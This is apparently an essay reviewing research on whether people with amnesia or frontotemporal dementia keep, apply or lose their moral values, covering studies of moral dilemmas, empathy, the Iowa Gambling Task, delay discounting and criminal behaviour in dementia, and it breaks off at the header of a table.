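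In *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* (2001), Matthew Lieberman and colleagues asked amnesic patients and healthy people to rank art prints by how much they liked them, choose between some of the prints, and later rank them again. In both groups, the chosen prints tended to move up and the rejected ones down. The patients' rankings changed about as much as the healthy people's, although the patients could not remember which prints they had chosen. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that behaviour can change attitudes even when people don't remember the behaviour.

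This would matter for moral character, because people may become more generous partly by acting generously. But the method has a statistical flaw, which Keith Chen and Jane Risen describe in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010). Suppose a woman ranks two posters next to each other. Like all such rankings, hers is a slightly inaccurate measure of what she likes. If she then chooses the Monet, she probably liked it a little better all along, so it will probably move up in a second ranking even though her taste has not changed. Chen and Risen asked some people to choose only after they had completed both rankings. Part of the usual shift still appeared, although the choice could not have caused it.

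An amnesic patient would show this false shift as readily as anyone else, since it doesn't depend on memory. In *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Depends on Episodic Memory* (2017), Mariam Chammat and colleagues tried to correct for the flaw. Healthy participants changed how much they valued an item only if they correctly remembered their choice, and amnesic patients showed no change for items they had forgotten. The original finding was probably at least partly an artefact. The studies of Boswell and the Korsakoff patients don't have this flaw, because the researchers decided in advance which person would be the good one.

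### Feelings that outlast the memory of their cause

An event may still affect someone's attitude after he has forgotten it because the feeling it caused lasts longer than the memory. Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, studied five patients with severe amnesia from damage to both hippocampi and five healthy people. On one day the participants watched sad film clips, such as the funeral in *Steel Magnolias*, and on another day funny ones. They rated their feelings before the clips, immediately afterwards, after a memory test five to ten minutes later, and again about half an hour after the clips.

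The healthy people remembered roughly six to eight times as many details as the patients, according to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*. Some patients remembered nothing. One woman who cried for several minutes during the sad clips could not recall any details of them afterwards, but she was still sad more than half an hour later. Feelings outlasted memories in all five patients, which is more convincing than an average over so few people would be.

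In *Feelings without memory in Alzheimer disease*, Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014) repeated the experiment with 17 people who probably had Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people matched for age, sex and education. The patients' sadness also lasted for more than 30 minutes. Discover's *The memory fades the emotion remains* reports that four patients remembered no facts about the sad films. All four were still sad after the memory test, and three were sad half an hour after the films.

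Guzmán-Vélez and colleagues suggest that forgetting can even prolong sadness, because someone who can't find the reason for her sadness keeps looking for it, and the search keeps drawing her attention back to the feeling. Similarly, one of Feinstein's patients said that when she felt very sad she had to find out why, and that bad feelings "don't go away". As evidence, Guzmán-Vélez and colleagues report that people who remembered less were sadder at the last rating (a correlation of −0.37 across all 34 participants). But this figure combines patients with healthy people. If the patients remembered less and also stayed sad for longer, for whatever reason, the correlation would be negative even if memory had no effect on sadness within either group. The psychologist Merel Kindt pointed out to National Geographic that the researchers could have tested the idea directly by telling the patients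 why they were sad.

The patients stayed sad for half an hour, but as far as anyone measured, they did not come to dislike films or the people who showed them. The feeling may simply have faded slowly, like a racing heart after a run. Still, the longer a feeling lasts, the more time the brain has to connect it with a face or a room. A patient who forgets a nurse's insult within a minute but feels low for half an hour might come to dislike her that way. No one has tested whether this is how Boswell learned whom to avoid.

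### The dispute over the Iowa Gambling Task

Boswell's lessons were simple because the pleasant person was always pleasant, but real people are less consistent. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player has to learn what is good for him when good and bad results are mixed. He draws cards from four decks, usually 100 cards in total. In the standard version, every card from two of the decks pays $100, but occasional penalties add up to $1,250 over ten cards, for an average net loss of $250. Every card from the other two decks pays only $50, but the penalties add up to $250 over ten cards, for an average net gain of $250.

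Healthy players usually come to prefer the low-paying decks. Oliver Turnbull and Cathryn Evans reported in *Preserved Complex Emotion-Based Learning in Amnesia* (2006) that one profoundly amnesic patient learned the task normally. The same year, Klemens Gutbrod and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in *Decision-Making in Amnesia*, where nine of eleven amnesic patients did no better than chance. The patients' skin conductance rose after large penalties, so the losses affected them. But unlike the healthy players, they did not sweat more before drawing from a bad deck than from a good one.

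Patients with hippocampal damage also failed in a study by Rupa Gupta and colleagues, *Declarative Memory Is Critical for Sustained Advantageous Complex Decision-Making* (2009). They did not develop a preference for either the good or the bad decks, even when they could draw the next card immediately. In *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior*, Rubin, Watson and colleagues (2014) describe the patients' approach as "lose-shift", meaning that they switched decks after a loss. This doesn't work, because penalties are as frequent in the good decks as in the bad ones. One good deck and one bad deck have a penalty on about half the cards, and the other two have one on a tenth of the cards. A player who switches after penalties ends up favouring the two decks with rare penalties, one of which is bad.

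Patients with vmPFC damage fail differently, by developing a preference for the bad decks. Rubin and colleagues infer that people use the hippocampus to keep track of which deck led to which result, and the vmPFC to turn this information into a good strategy. They point out that one of Gupta's patients, who had damage to the amygdalae as well as the hippocampi, also had no preference, whereas people with damage only to the amygdalae tend to prefer the bad decks.

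The task does not obviously require episodic memory. A player could form a rough impression of each deck that rose with every gain and fell with every loss, without remembering any particular card. Amnesic patients can learn from unreliable feedback in other tasks. In the Weather Prediction task, they guess from patterned cards whether rain or sunshine will follow, and they improve although no card is always right. But those patterns are visible on every trial, whereas the decks in the gambling task look alike, and the player must weigh frequent gains against occasional heavy losses. One hundred cards may also be too few for a slow form of learning. Palombo (2019) uses brain scans and evidence from amnesia to examine whether the hippocampus helps people learn values by trial and error. A role for the hippocampus would be unexpected because psychologists have traditionally regarded this kind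 of learning as gradual and habitual.

Differences between patients could explain the rest of the conflict. Gutbrod's group included people with damage near the vmPFC, which can impair performance on its own, although Gupta's results suggest this probably wasn't the only cause. Two of Gutbrod's eleven patients did not perform at chance, and Turnbull and Evans may have studied a similar patient. Their single case shows that a severely amnesic person can sometimes learn the task, but the group studies show that most can't, at least in one sitting, and are a better guide to amnesia's usual effect.

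Many moral lessons resemble the gambling task, though the task itself has no moral content. A charming friend who lets you down badly twice a year is like a high-paying deck. An amnesic patient could easily learn to like him without ever learning to distrust him.

### Growing up with a damaged hippocampus

Most of the patients in these experiments had adult values before their brain damage. People with developmental amnesia lost hippocampal tissue at birth or in childhood, so they had to acquire their values afterward. Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three of them in *Differential Effects of Early Hippocampal Pathology on Episodic and Semantic Memory* (1997). The best known is Jon, who was born very prematurely and had prolonged convulsions at four. His hippocampi are about half the normal size.

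All three went to mainstream schools, where they learned to read and acquired roughly normal general knowledge. But they could not reliably describe what they had done that day. They lost their way and forgot appointments, and their parents said they could not safely be left alone. *No evidence that ‘fast-mapping’ benefits novel learning in healthy Older adults* relates this pattern to the theory that people have two learning systems, a fast one in the hippocampus and a slower one in other parts of the cortex. A child who forgets each geography lesson might still learn the capital of France if enough lessons mention it.

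Parents teach much of morality by repetition too. A child hears "say sorry" and "give it back" hundreds of times, and a slow learning system could learn these lessons even if she forgets each time she heard them. H.C. is an encouraging example, because she gets on well with people despite difficulties that matter socially, such as trouble recognising a face she has studied from changing angles.

*Social cognition in a case of amnesia with neurodevelopmental mechanisms* describes M.L., a young adult whose amnesia dates from complications around birth. He could recall facts about his meetings with one examiner but had no sense of reliving them. He scored normally on tests of empathy and of the basic ability to work out what others think, but he had difficulty with complex social judgements.

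Researchers have tested Jon's memory for decades, but no published study appears to have used conduct to measure the moral values of Jon or anyone else with developmental amnesia. Researchers could easily start by asking teachers and siblings to rate how reliably a child with the condition keeps promises, and by giving these children a chance to cheat at a game and comparing them with classmates.

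Good results would strengthen the case that people can acquire values without normal episodic memory, although Jon, like H.C., may rely on what remains of his hippocampi. They would be weaker evidence of how those values formed. Someone with normal general knowledge can learn, as a fact, that stealing is wrong, much as he learns the capital of France, so his honesty might depend on semantic memory, on learned feelings like Boswell's, or on both.

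### Old concerns and new objects

Amnesic adults can learn to like a melody or a face and to avoid someone who has treated them badly. They can also form an attitude to a stranger from a story about his conduct and keep it for weeks. But in all these cases the patient applied a concern he already had to something new. The Korsakoff patients disliked the second man because they already objected to wife-beating, and Boswell preferred kind treatment before he met the three members of staff. No experiment has shown an amnesic adult coming to care about something he was indifferent to before, such as the suffering of farm animals.

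A considered moral principle requires still more. Suppose a man concludes from an argument that he should stop eating meat. To hold this as a principle, he must keep the conclusion after the conversation ends, apply it to a soup he has never seen before, and follow it when he would rather eat meat. It also helps if he can remember his reasons when someone challenges them, or drop the principle if they turn out to be bad. Revising an opinion of a person when new evidence appears takes a similar skill, which liking the right photograph doesn't require.

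Dense amnesia probably makes principles like this hard to acquire, because the patient forgets the argument within minutes. He might still come to feel uneasy about meat after many conversations about it. K.C. learned some new facts through repetition, so a patient might even learn the conclusion, particularly if it followed from something he already believed. Researchers could test this by discussing one unfamiliar moral question with patients every day for a month, leaving a second question undiscussed as a control, and then checking whether the patients' choices changed only on the first. Without an experiment like this, there is no good evidence on whether amnesic adults can acquire a moral principle.

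## Moral judgement and choice without episodic memory

Suppose a woman discovers that her best friend's husband is having an affair. She already cares about honesty and her friend, so she can decide what to do without acquiring any new value. But she will probably remember how her friend took bad news before, and picture the conversation and the weeks after it. Psychologists call this picturing mental simulation, and people with hippocampal damage are poor at it. In a 2018 review, McCormick and colleagues reported that they have trouble picturing even invented scenes unrelated to their own past or future, though some researchers dispute this.

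A patient might therefore keep the values he had before his illness but apply them differently, because he can't picture how his choices would affect people. The most direct evidence comes from studies using moral dilemmas.

### Fifty written cases

In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) compared five men whose hippocampi had shrunk after limbic encephalitis, a brain inflammation caused by the immune system, with eleven healthy men of similar age and general intelligence. Brain scans showed no consistent difference between the groups outside the hippocampus, and the patients' amygdalae were of normal size, so it is much easier to isolate the effect of hippocampal damage in these men than in H.M. or K.C.

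Their amnesia was also much milder than K.C.'s. On average, the left hippocampus was 17 per cent smaller than in the healthy men and the right was 12 per cent smaller, whereas K.C. had lost most of both. When the patients described events from their lives, they gave about two-thirds as many episodic details as healthy people did. The study therefore tested patients with weakened episodic memory, and a patient with none might answer differently.

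Each man read 50 short cases on a screen and had 25 seconds after each to say whether he would do what it proposed. The cases came from a 2007 study by Michael Koenigs and colleagues of patients with vmPFC damage, and were changed slightly for British readers. They fall into four classes.

| Class of case | Example of the proposed act | "Yes" answers, patients | "Yes" answers, healthy men |
|---|---|---|---|
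| Non-moral (18 cases) | Steering a harvester towards the larger crop of turnips | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Impersonal (11 cases) | Keeping the cash from a wealthy stranger's lost wallet | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Personal, low conflict (8 cases) | Leaving an injured hiker by the road to protect leather car seats | 0% | 2.7% |
| Personal, high conflict (13 cases) | Shooting a dying sailor to save the rest of the crew | 33.8% | 65.0% |

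In the sailor case, the reader imagines being the captain of a submarine under an iceberg. An explosion has used up most of the oxygen and injured a crew member, who will die whatever the captain does. The others can reach the surface alive only if the captain shoots the injured man now.

The patients accepted this kind of killing about half as often as the healthy men. Their answers in the other three classes were similar to the healthy men's, so they evidently understood the cases and could remember each one long enough to answer it. None of the five would have left the hiker by the road or done anything else proposed in the low-conflict cases.

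Koenigs's six patients with vmPFC damage said yes to 70.5 per cent of the high-conflict cases. That is only about five points above McCormick's eleven healthy men, so the two kinds of patient are less symmetrically opposed than McCormick and colleagues suggest. Koenigs's patients accepted killing more often than his healthy participants did, so those participants must have been less willing to kill than McCormick's healthy men. McCormick's men may have been unusually willing, which would make the hippocampal patients look more reluctant than they were.

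### Why the patients refused

McCormick and colleagues start from the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory of moral judgement, in which a case like the submarine sets an emotional aversion to killing against a calculation of the lives saved. The healthy men described something similar when the researchers questioned them after the task. They had felt how terrible it would be to kill someone, and then thought about the people who would live. Most of them had also pictured the high-conflict scenes more vividly than the other scenes.

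Most of the patients reported only a gut feeling that they shouldn't harm anyone, and they had not pictured the scenes in particular detail. McCormick and colleagues infer that these patients, without picturing a scene and its consequences, decide by their aversion to causing harm. They suggest that patients with vmPFC damage also picture less but have lost this aversion too, so they decide by the number of survivors.

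The researchers also recorded skin conductance. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people who respond more strongly to such dilemmas are less likely to accept the harm, and that patients with vmPFC damage accept it without the usual response beforehand. McCormick's patients responded more strongly than the healthy men to the high-conflict cases, as the theory would predict, but also to the non-moral case about turnips. Both groups' responses rose between the non-moral and the high-conflict cases, and the rise was not reliably larger in the patients. McCormick and colleagues think a general disorder of bodily responses is unlikely, since such patients usually respond normally. But the patients may simply have been nervous about taking a test, which would not require a disorder.

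McCormick and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work with healthy people could suggest the opposite result, with people who picture less being more willing to kill. The victim's death may be easier to picture than the rescue of the crew, so a vivid imagination could make the killing harder to accept. Their explanation works only if healthy people also picture the rescue, and vividly enough to overcome their horror at the killing. The men's answers afterwards don't establish this.

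Ordinary forgetting might explain the refusals without any appeal to imagery. During the task, the healthy men worked out rules for when killing was excusable, such as when the victim was already dying or when a leader responsible for everyone's safety had to decide. Such rules are easier to develop if you remember how you decided earlier cases. The patients judged each case separately, by what felt right. They also had to explain their decisions only after all 50 cases, and a man who has forgotten his reasons may well say he went by instinct. Researchers could largely remove this problem by giving each participant a single dilemma and asking for his reasons immediately.

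### Other studies of the same dilemmas

Earlier the same year, *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia* (Craver and Keven, 2016) had reported on similar patients. By McCormick's account, it did not find that amnesia made people more likely to refuse. McCormick and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the disagreement. The patients in the earlier study had damage beyond the hippocampus, perhaps in the amygdalae. They were also asked whether an act was morally acceptable, not whether they would do it, and it is easier to stay calm when judging a harmful act than when deciding whether to carry it out.

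Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021), in *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, asked amnesic patients with medial temporal lobe damage and a comparison group whether harmful acts were acceptable, wording the questions sometimes in personal terms and sometimes in abstract ones. They expected the patients to differ from the comparison group only with the personal wording, which should prompt people to imagine the situation. But the wording made no difference to either group. In both versions, the patients were less willing than the comparison group to accept the harm, and they rated the acts as more emotionally intense. The one exception was a patient whose damage reached both amygdalae.

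A separate group of researchers has replicated the main effect using a question about acceptability, so wording is a poor explanation for Craver and Keven's result. Amygdala damage is a better candidate. If the amygdala contributes to the aversion to harm, a patient without it has less aversion to overcome, and this could hide the effect of hippocampal damage. But this explanation rests largely on one exceptional patient. H.M. would have been an interesting comparison because he had lost most or all of both amygdalae, but according to the 2018 review, nobody thoroughly examined his value-based decisions.

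Verfaellie and colleagues conclude that people need mental simulation to weigh an act against its outcome, but their experiment gives this limited support. They chose the personal wording because they expected it to make people simulate the event, but it made no difference. There is now fair evidence that many patients with hippocampal damage are more reluctant to kill one person to save several, but the reason is still uncertain.

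### What the relatives noticed

McCormick and colleagues also asked a close relative of each of their five patients to complete the Iowa Scales of Personality Change. The relatives had known the men for 32 years on average. On a seven-point scale, being easily overwhelmed increased the most, by an average of 2.4 points, followed by dependency at 2.0. Lack of stamina, lack of initiative and social withdrawal each rose by 1.8 points. The patients mostly described themselves as more emotional or more nervous around other people.

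In these ratings, McCormick's patients became more withdrawn and showed less initiative, even though they had no consistent damage outside the hippocampus. K.C. also became quieter after his accident, and hippocampal damage may explain more of that change than the comparison with the gregarious D.A. suggested.

None of the five largest changes is a moral failing. McCormick and colleagues compared their patients' ratings with published ratings for seven patients with vmPFC damage. Irritability had risen by 2.1 points in the vmPFC patients but only 0.2 in their own. Inappropriate emotion had risen by 2.3 points in the vmPFC patients and 0.8 in their own.

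However, the two groups did not reliably differ on most traits, including insensitivity and impulsivity. McCormick and colleagues treat this as a sign that hippocampal damage can change such traits too. The comparison is too weak to establish that. The groups had only five and seven patients, so even a large difference could go undetected, and the relatives in the older study used a different rating scale. But the result is a reason not to assume that hippocampal damage leaves someone's consideration for others unchanged.

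### Judging a person by one act

People also apply their values when they judge someone. Croft, Duff and colleagues (2010), in *Detestable or marvelous?*, asked patients to judge the moral character of unfamiliar people. The patients then saw scenarios in which these people did something good, bad or neutral, and judged them again. Patients with hippocampal damage changed their judgements most, patients with vmPFC damage changed them least, and a comparison group with damage elsewhere in the brain was in between.

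Rubin and colleagues report that after the scenarios the hippocampal patients rated people as either very good or very bad. They explain this by saying that the hippocampus supplies context from other experiences, without which a patient gives too much weight to what he has just seen. But the people in the experiment were strangers, so nobody could set their behaviour against earlier dealings with them, as you might when a friend who has been kind for ten years is rude one evening. The patients may instead have lacked a more general caution, based on first impressions that turned out to be wrong. Or they may have forgotten their first ratings, while the healthy participants remembered theirs and didn't want to stray too far from them.

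Johnson and colleagues' Korsakoff patients seem to show the opposite, because their opinions of the good man and the bad man were less extreme than other people's. But they gave those ratings about 20 days after hearing the stories. An amnesic person's opinion may change a lot when he witnesses an act, then weaken over the following weeks as he loses the details that would have kept it strong.

The hippocampal patients could still tell good behaviour from bad, and they cared about the difference. They had difficulty judging proportion, which is important to fairness because it is unfair to condemn a person for a single act, even if the act was bad.

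### Empathy and generosity

Beadle, Tranel and colleagues (2013) began the study reported in *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* after relatives of amnesic patients told them that the patients had become worse at understanding other people's feelings, showing compassion and offering help. The researchers gave empathy questionnaires to three patients whose hippocampi had been damaged by events such as cardiac arrest, and to three healthy people of the same sex and similar age and education.

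The clearest difference was in perspective-taking, the habit of imagining how things look to someone else. The patients scored 14.7 out of 28 on average, and the healthy people scored 22. On a questionnaire about being moved by other people's feelings, with scores from −132 to 132, the patients averaged 22 and the healthy people 74. Several other differences were not statistically reliable. Even the clear ones should be treated with caution, because with three people in each group, the patients would all score higher or all score lower than every healthy person one time in ten by chance alone.

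The evidence of a loss is weakest for compassion, the part of empathy closest to a value. The patients scored 20.3 out of 28 and the healthy people 23, but the difference was not reliable. An earlier sample of healthy older adults had averaged 20.8. Two relatives also took part. One rated a male patient as more compassionate than he rated himself. The other rated a female patient as somewhat less compassionate than she rated herself, and as far worse at taking another person's perspective.

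Two of the patients took a second set of tests, in which they listened to a recording of a man who makes small talk and then reveals that it is the anniversary of his son's death. Both became sadder, by about as much as the healthy people matched to them, but only the healthy people rated themselves as more sympathetic or compassionate than before.

They also read notes from two supposed opponents in a game. One described running errands and being followed by another car, and the other described having a potentially fatal skin cancer. After each note, the participants divided $10 between themselves and the writer. Seven healthy people gave an average of $4.14 to the first opponent and $5.71 to the one with cancer. One patient gave $4 both times, and the other gave $6 both times.

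Beadle and colleagues regard this as a lack of response to another person's need, though the patients were not stingy. They gave an average of $5, about the same as the healthy people gave across both games, and one gave a stranger with no special troubles more than the healthy average for a man with cancer. But they did not adjust their giving to the particular person. The note did not make either patient sadder, although the recording had. A grieving voice can affect a listener directly, but a reader has to imagine the man from a few written lines, which is harder for someone with hippocampal damage.

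This result is only suggestive because it comes from two patients. Both gave amounts within the ordinary range, and some healthy people probably gave both opponents the same amount. The patients might also have forgotten the note by the time they divided the money. *EEG and fMRI evidence for autobiographical memory reactivation in empathy* takes a milder view of the research as a whole, describing amnesic patients' ability to understand other people's minds as intact or only slightly impaired.

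Research on healthy people offers some support for the idea that imagination makes the difference. Rubin and colleagues describe work by Brendan Gaesser and Daniel Schacter in which people said they were more willing to help someone after vividly imagining doing so or remembering having helped in the past. If this effect depends on episodic memory, amnesic patients would lack the increase but keep their baseline willingness to help.

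### Waiting for a larger reward

Choices between money now and more money later have no moral content, but they can test more exactly what imagination adds to valuing. K.C. could not picture his own future at all. When Endel Tulving asked him what he would be doing the next day, K.C. didn't know. He described his mind as blank and said it was like being told to find a chair in an empty room.

Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011), in *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, found that K.C., like other people, would wait for a larger sum if it was large enough, and valued it less the longer the delay. He should have taken whatever he could get immediately if people value a future reward by imagining how they will enjoy it, and he should always have chosen the larger sum, however long the wait, if time meant nothing to him. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals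 with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, compared his choices over delays of up to ten years with those of 18 healthy people. For both $100 and $2,000, his pattern was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. D.A. and H.C. also made normal choices.

K.C. presumably relied on general knowledge. He knew that money is useful and that ten years is a long time, and he didn't need to picture himself in a shop to judge that $2,000 was worth waiting some time for. YFile, York University's news service, reports a similar explanation from the research team, who say that people with episodic amnesia do much better at decisions about the future when they don't have to construct a story about it.

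He also seems to have been sensitive to regret, though the evidence is indirect. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But most people also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. These preferences are inconsistent, because the second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from each option.

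Psychologists sometimes explain this pattern, known as the Allais paradox, by the regret people expect to feel if they give up a guaranteed million and end up with nothing. Craver and colleagues report that K.C. was as susceptible to it as healthy people were. This doesn't establish that he anticipated regret, since someone might simply prefer certainty. In conversation, K.C. could explain that a person who regrets something might "try to make it right", but he could not think of anything that he or his mother regretted. He apparently understood what remorse requires but could not remember any wrongs to feel remorse about.

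Imagination does affect these choices in healthy people. According to the 2018 review, they become more patient if they first imagine a particular use for the money, such as spending $42 at a theatre in two months. People with hippocampal damage did not. So people can value the future without picturing it, but picturing it vividly can lead them to value it more.

The normal results may hold only for choices that can be explained to the patient in words. Patt (2023) notes that hippocampal damage consistently disrupts animals' choices between earlier and later rewards, while human patients do well on the standard tasks. A rat has to learn how long a delay is by waiting through it, whereas K.C. only had to be told. A patient who had to learn from experience which choices are better in the long run might do much worse, as most amnesic patients do in the Iowa Gambling Task.

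### Changed values or changed application

Suppose a man would once have shot the sailor to save the crew, but now refuses. We could say he cares less about the crew, or more about not killing. Either way, the crew's survival influences his choice less than it once would have, and that sounds like a change of values.

But a short-sighted man who no longer waves to his friends across the street hasn't become unfriendly, because with glasses he would wave as he always did. Similarly, if the amnesic man would give the crew as much weight as before once he could see what would happen to them, he still values their lives as he always did but has trouble applying that value. McCormick and colleagues suggest that an experiment could separate the two possibilities by showing patients the scene and its consequences in pictures that stayed in front of them throughout. If the patients then accepted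 the killing about as often as healthy people, they would have had the same values all along. If they still refused, their aversion to harm itself had probably grown stronger, as their higher ratings of emotional intensity might suggest.

Nobody tested these patients before they fell ill, so we can only infer that they changed by comparing them with other people. Some of McCormick's five men may always have refused to kill anyone for any reason. The comparisons still favour a change in how the patients apply their values. A general loss of concern for others should have made them more willing to abandon the hiker and less willing to share $10 with a stranger, and neither happened. K.C.'s choices about money likewise suggest that someone can give the future its usual weight without being able to imagine it. The evidence on dilemmas is harder to interpret, because either a poor imagination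 or a stronger aversion to harm would lead to the same refusal.

If imagination is the main difficulty, amnesic people should do best where a familiar rule is enough, such as returning a lost wallet or thanking the nurse. That would fit H.M.'s good manners. They should do worse when the right choice depends on one person's situation, as with the woman deciding whether to tell her friend about the affair. After losing her memory, she could be as honest and as fond of her friend as before, and still tell her at a bad time.

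## How frontotemporal dementia changes conduct and values

Someone in the early years of behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) may remember a friend's birthday but no longer care whether the friend is happy. Relatives often notice the change before anyone suspects dementia, and some come to feel that they are living with a different person. By contrast, an amnesic woman who tells her friend about an affair at a bad time may still care deeply about her.

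### How the disease begins

In *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia* (2026), Ana, a doctor, describes the illness of her partner Patrick, a physiotherapist she had known as attentive and gentle. At 53 he became restless and very talkative, and many of his jokes were about sex. He also ate a lot of ice cream, drank more and took less care of himself. Ana thought he was depressed, and eventually she had to make him see a neurologist. Doctors diagnosed bvFTD when he was 55. Soon afterwards one of his patients accused him of inappropriate behaviour.

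Patrick fell ill at a fairly typical age. Piguet, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Fourteen years later*, studied 110 patients at a clinic in Sydney. Their symptoms began at about 58 on average, with a range from 32 to nearly 75, and the clinic first assessed them more than four years later. Ana's first guess was also common. *Reference‐Group Adjusted Behavioural Dysfunction Questionnaire Score Discriminates Highly Behavioural‐Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* (2025) reports that about half of patients first receive a psychiatric diagnosis, most often major depression, and that the correct diagnosis can take up to six years.

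Five of the six features in the criteria of Rascovsky and colleagues concern conduct. Disinhibition includes socially inappropriate behaviour, loss of manners and rash or careless acts. Apathy and inertia involve a loss of drive. Patients who lose sympathy or empathy respond less to other people's needs and feelings, or show less warmth and interest in company. Compulsive behaviour ranges from simple repeated movements to elaborate rituals and stock phrases. Changes in eating include new food preferences, bingeing, heavier drinking or smoking, and putting inedible things in the mouth. Except for the changes in eating, these features count only if they appear early, which usually means within the first three years. All five must persist or recur.

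Apathy is more common than disinhibition, although disinhibited patients attract the most attention. Piguet and colleagues found apathy or inertia in 89 per cent of their patients and loss of sympathy or empathy in 83 per cent. Disinhibition and changes in eating each affected 81 per cent, and repetitive or compulsive behaviour affected 53 per cent. Only eight of the 110 patients had disinhibition and loss of empathy but no apathy.

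Apathy makes it harder to tell what has happened to a patient's values. A father who no longer phones his daughter may have stopped caring about her, or he may still care but never get round to calling. The criteria list these problems separately, but his daughter can't tell from the missing calls which one is the cause.

### Patients whose commitments changed

The criteria don't cover what a patient believes in. The neurologist Bruce Miller became interested in the subject after several of his patients with frontotemporal dementia changed their politics, their religion or the way they dressed. In *Neuroanatomy of the self* (2001), he looked for similar changes in 72 consecutive patients with the disease. A social psychologist read their charts and picked out the patients whose political, social or religious values had changed dramatically. A change in style of dress also counted, according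 to the American Academy of Neurology's press release about the study, *Researchers Discover Mind's Key to Self-Image* (2001).

Seven of the 72 patients had changed in this way. Brain scans showed that the damage was worst in the right frontal lobe in six of them and in the right temporal lobe in the seventh. Only one of the other 65 patients had damage that was worst in the right frontal lobe.

One of Miller's patients, a charming and dynamic estate agent, used to wear expensive designer clothes and liked to dine in French restaurants. She began to choose cheap clothes and gaudy beads, asked strangers what their clothes had cost, and came to love fast food.

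Another was a 40-year-old man who sold his business and then lost every job he tried because of irresponsible behaviour. He had been self-reliant and quick to recognise his own mistakes, but now he blamed his employers. At home he had been tight-fisted and short-tempered, and he became relaxed and easy-going. His puritanical views on sex became tolerant and even experimental, and he urged his children to adopt his new views.

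The estate agent's case is weaker evidence of changed values. Her love of fast food may be the change in eating that most patients have, and asking strangers about prices is a lapse of manners. The businessman changed his mind about sex and took less responsibility for his work, and these changes are closer to what people ordinarily mean by a change in values. Some of his changes may also have been welcome, since he went from being a short-tempered father to a relaxed one.

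Seven in 72 may be an undercount. Doctors write charts to diagnose and treat people, so they could easily leave out that a patient had stopped going to church or started voting for another party. The psychologist also counted only dramatic changes, so a man who gradually lost interest in a cause he supported would probably not have been counted.

The link with the right frontal lobe is striking for such a small group, but right-sided damage is also associated with ordinary misconduct. *The Role of the Right Hemisphere in Emotional and Behavioral Disorders* (2019) describes a study by Mychack and colleagues in which 11 of 12 patients with mainly right-sided disease showed socially undesirable behaviour early on, compared with two of 19 with mainly left-sided disease. Miller concluded that people need a normal right frontal lobe to maintain their sense of self. This could be true even if the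 brain keeps values elsewhere and uses the right frontal lobe to act on them.

Not every such patient has mainly right-sided damage. *Neuroanatomical and cellular degeneration associated with a social disorder* (2023) describes two patients who developed rigid new belief systems. One had lost tissue mainly in the right frontal and temporal lobes and compulsively pursued themes of positivity and spirituality. The other had lost tissue mainly in the left temporal lobe and adopted a complex set of values centred on positivity and associated with the physical features and behaviour of pigs.

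### A new commitment or a loss of restraint

Suppose a married man has always found some colleagues attractive but has never approached them because he thinks it would be wrong. If a brain disease weakens his restraint, he may start making advances while still believing this is wrong. If the disease instead changes his commitment to his marriage, he will see nothing to be ashamed of. He may plan an affair calmly, defend it when his wife objects, and find his faithful friends narrow-minded.

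The two changes have different implications for where values are kept. A man who has lost only his restraint still has his old values, although they no longer control what he does. If he has a new commitment instead, he has lost the old value, or at least had it displaced. Miller's businessman seems to have had a new commitment, because he recommended his new views to his children. An impulse to break a rule doesn't by itself make someone want to teach others a different one.

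But people also invent justifications for what they have already done. The businessman may have lost his restraint first and then adopted a tolerant philosophy that excused him. It would help to know whether he defended the new views before he acted on them, and a doctor could often find out by asking a relative.

Some new commitments are hard to explain as the release of suppressed wishes. For example, the patient with the left-sided damage had probably not been suppressing an admiration for pigs. *Neurodegenerative Disease and the Experience of Homelessness* describes people who became more helpful to others while they were ill. Two had a form of frontotemporal dementia that begins with difficulty in producing speech. One started volunteering at a women's homeless shelter, and the other fed homeless people once a week and did the jobs nobody else wanted at a project involving dogs for the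 blind. Both did some of this work through their churches or alongside an active church life, so they may have been acting on values they already had. A third person, who had the semantic variant, seemed bothered by homelessness only after becoming ill.

Religious belief can also grow stronger. The review *Semantic dementia* reports that this is more common in frontotemporal dementia than in Alzheimer's disease, and suggests that impulsiveness, delusions and mental rigidity may reinforce worship. A newly devout patient may therefore care more about God, or may have become unable to stop repeating a routine. Observing whether his faith affects anything besides the routine, such as how he treats a neighbour he dislikes, could help distinguish the two.

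Patients can also lose a commitment without gaining another. The blackmailer described by Karcher and colleagues, for example, seems to have become indifferent to the risks without coming to believe that blackmail was acceptable. Losing a commitment in this way is probably more common than adopting a new one, since many patients become apathetic or lose empathy, and few of Miller's patients changed dramatically.

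### How often patients break the law

A 2015 study by Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues found criminal behaviour in 37.4 per cent of patients with bvFTD, 27.0 per cent of those with the semantic variant and 7.7 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease (summarised in Veggi and Roveta, 2025, *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates*). The patients with bvFTD committed many kinds of offence, including stalking, trespassing and traffic violations. Those with the semantic variant mostly stole things, often because an object attracted them or they felt compelled to take it.

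Doctors can mistake one dementia for another while the patient is alive, so a later study used only cases confirmed by examining the brain after death. For *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019) read the medical records of 119 Swedish patients with frontotemporal dementia and 101 with Alzheimer's disease. They found criminal behaviour in 42.0 per cent of the patients with frontotemporal dementia and 14.9 per cent of those with Alzheimer's. Some patients committed more than one kind of offence.

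| Criminal behaviour | Frontotemporal dementia | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
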